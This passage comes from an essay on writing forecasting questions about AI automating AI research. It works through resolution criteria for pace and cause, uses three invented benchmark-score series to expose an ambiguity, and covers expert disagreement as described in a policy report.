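At 45 points a year, progress is 30 points above the baseline, and the causal condition requires AI to account for more than 15 of those 30. Without AI, the pace would then be below 30 points a year, so the progress multiplier has to be above 1.5. The answer to the whole question is yes only if both the pace and causal conditions are met. If the judges can't determine the cause, they should score the pace forecasts and cancel the cause forecasts, instead of treating missing evidence as a no. Forecasters therefore need to give separate probabilities for pace and cause.

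### Three invented series

Suppose the question is open and the best public model scores 180 at the start of a twelve-month period. The table gives three invented paths. In each, an outside report attributes two-thirds of any gain above the baseline to research done by AI.

| Series | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 192 | 204 | 216 | 228 | 48 |
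| B | 180 | 188 | 195 | 203 | 210 | 30 |
| C | 180 | 182 | 184 | 186 | 228 | 48 |

Series A qualifies because its gain is 33 points above the baseline and AI supplied 22 of those points. Series B doesn't qualify, although its progress ran at twice the earlier pace and might meet the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. People who disagree about whether Series B is an intelligence explosion can still agree on the answer to this question.

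Series C is ambiguous. For nine months progress was about half as fast as the baseline, and then one model added 42 points. Perhaps a company had kept a series of improving models to itself and released only the last. One judge could say yes, because the year's gain exceeds 45 points. Another could say no, because the question is whether progress *ran* at three times the pace for a year, and for most of the year it didn't. The wording in the table supports both answers because it states how long the period must be but not how the gain must be spread over it.

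The fix is to also require that each half of the twelve months bring at least twice the baseline pace, or about 15 points. Series A gains 24 points in each half and still qualifies. Series C gains 4 and then 44, so it fails. A real acceleration that began with such a jump could still qualify later, because the question remains open until the end of 2029. If the six months after the jump brought another 15 points, the twelve months from the middle of the first year would qualify, with a gain of 59. That seems right, because 59 points is almost four years of progress at the old pace. If the jump was a single event, no twelve-month period would qualify.

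The repair doesn't show when the company made its progress. Internal models might have improved steadily throughout Series C, but the public scores would show this only on the release date. Someone who needs to know the internal pace, such as a regulator, would have to measure the best score of any model, released or not, and give an outside body the power to collect those scores. A forecast based on that measure would be more relevant to safety but harder to settle.

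Field and colleagues found that researchers saw this trade-off in proposals for regulatory limits. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. The ECI question has the same problem, because models could gain 45 points on tasks with checkable answers while their research judgement barely improved. Adding a second question about judgement would help more than making the first one vaguer.

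### When the answer does not end the argument

A forecast can have a clear outcome without settling whether the theory behind it is right. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), warned that new data might not resolve disagreement on the subject in advance, and that an intelligence explosion could be hard either to detect early or to rule out.

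The participants had different models of how automation works. In one, AI takes over more and more of the work and the gains compound until people are no longer involved. Another starts the same way, but the gains become too small to keep the process going. Some participants expected that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back everything else. Others expected that research, even if it moved very fast, would keep producing new kinds of work for people.

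Each side can explain away awkward evidence. When AI agents struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, the optimist could expect the gains to speed up the automation of the rest. The sceptic could reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and grade, so rapid progress would only bring the next obstacle sooner. Series A would not force the sceptic to concede, nor would a no at the end of 2029 force the optimist to.

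Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance how the answer to a question would change their forecasts. Each would give a probability of an explosion by some later date, then the probability they would give if the answer were yes and if it were no. Anyone whose probability would hardly change is disagreeing about something the question doesn't measure. METR's pilot did this on a small scale and found one result, success on month-long research projects, that would bring the two groups close to agreement about acceleration.

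Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether people keep having to take on new kinds of task as AI automates the old ones, which would bear more directly on the choice between models. A company could list its researchers' tasks every six months and record which were new and which AI had taken over. If new tasks stopped appearing, it would be much harder to argue that there will always be more research work for people. But almost all such information now comes from what they call "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, so before anyone made a forecast, a company would have to agree to publish its list.
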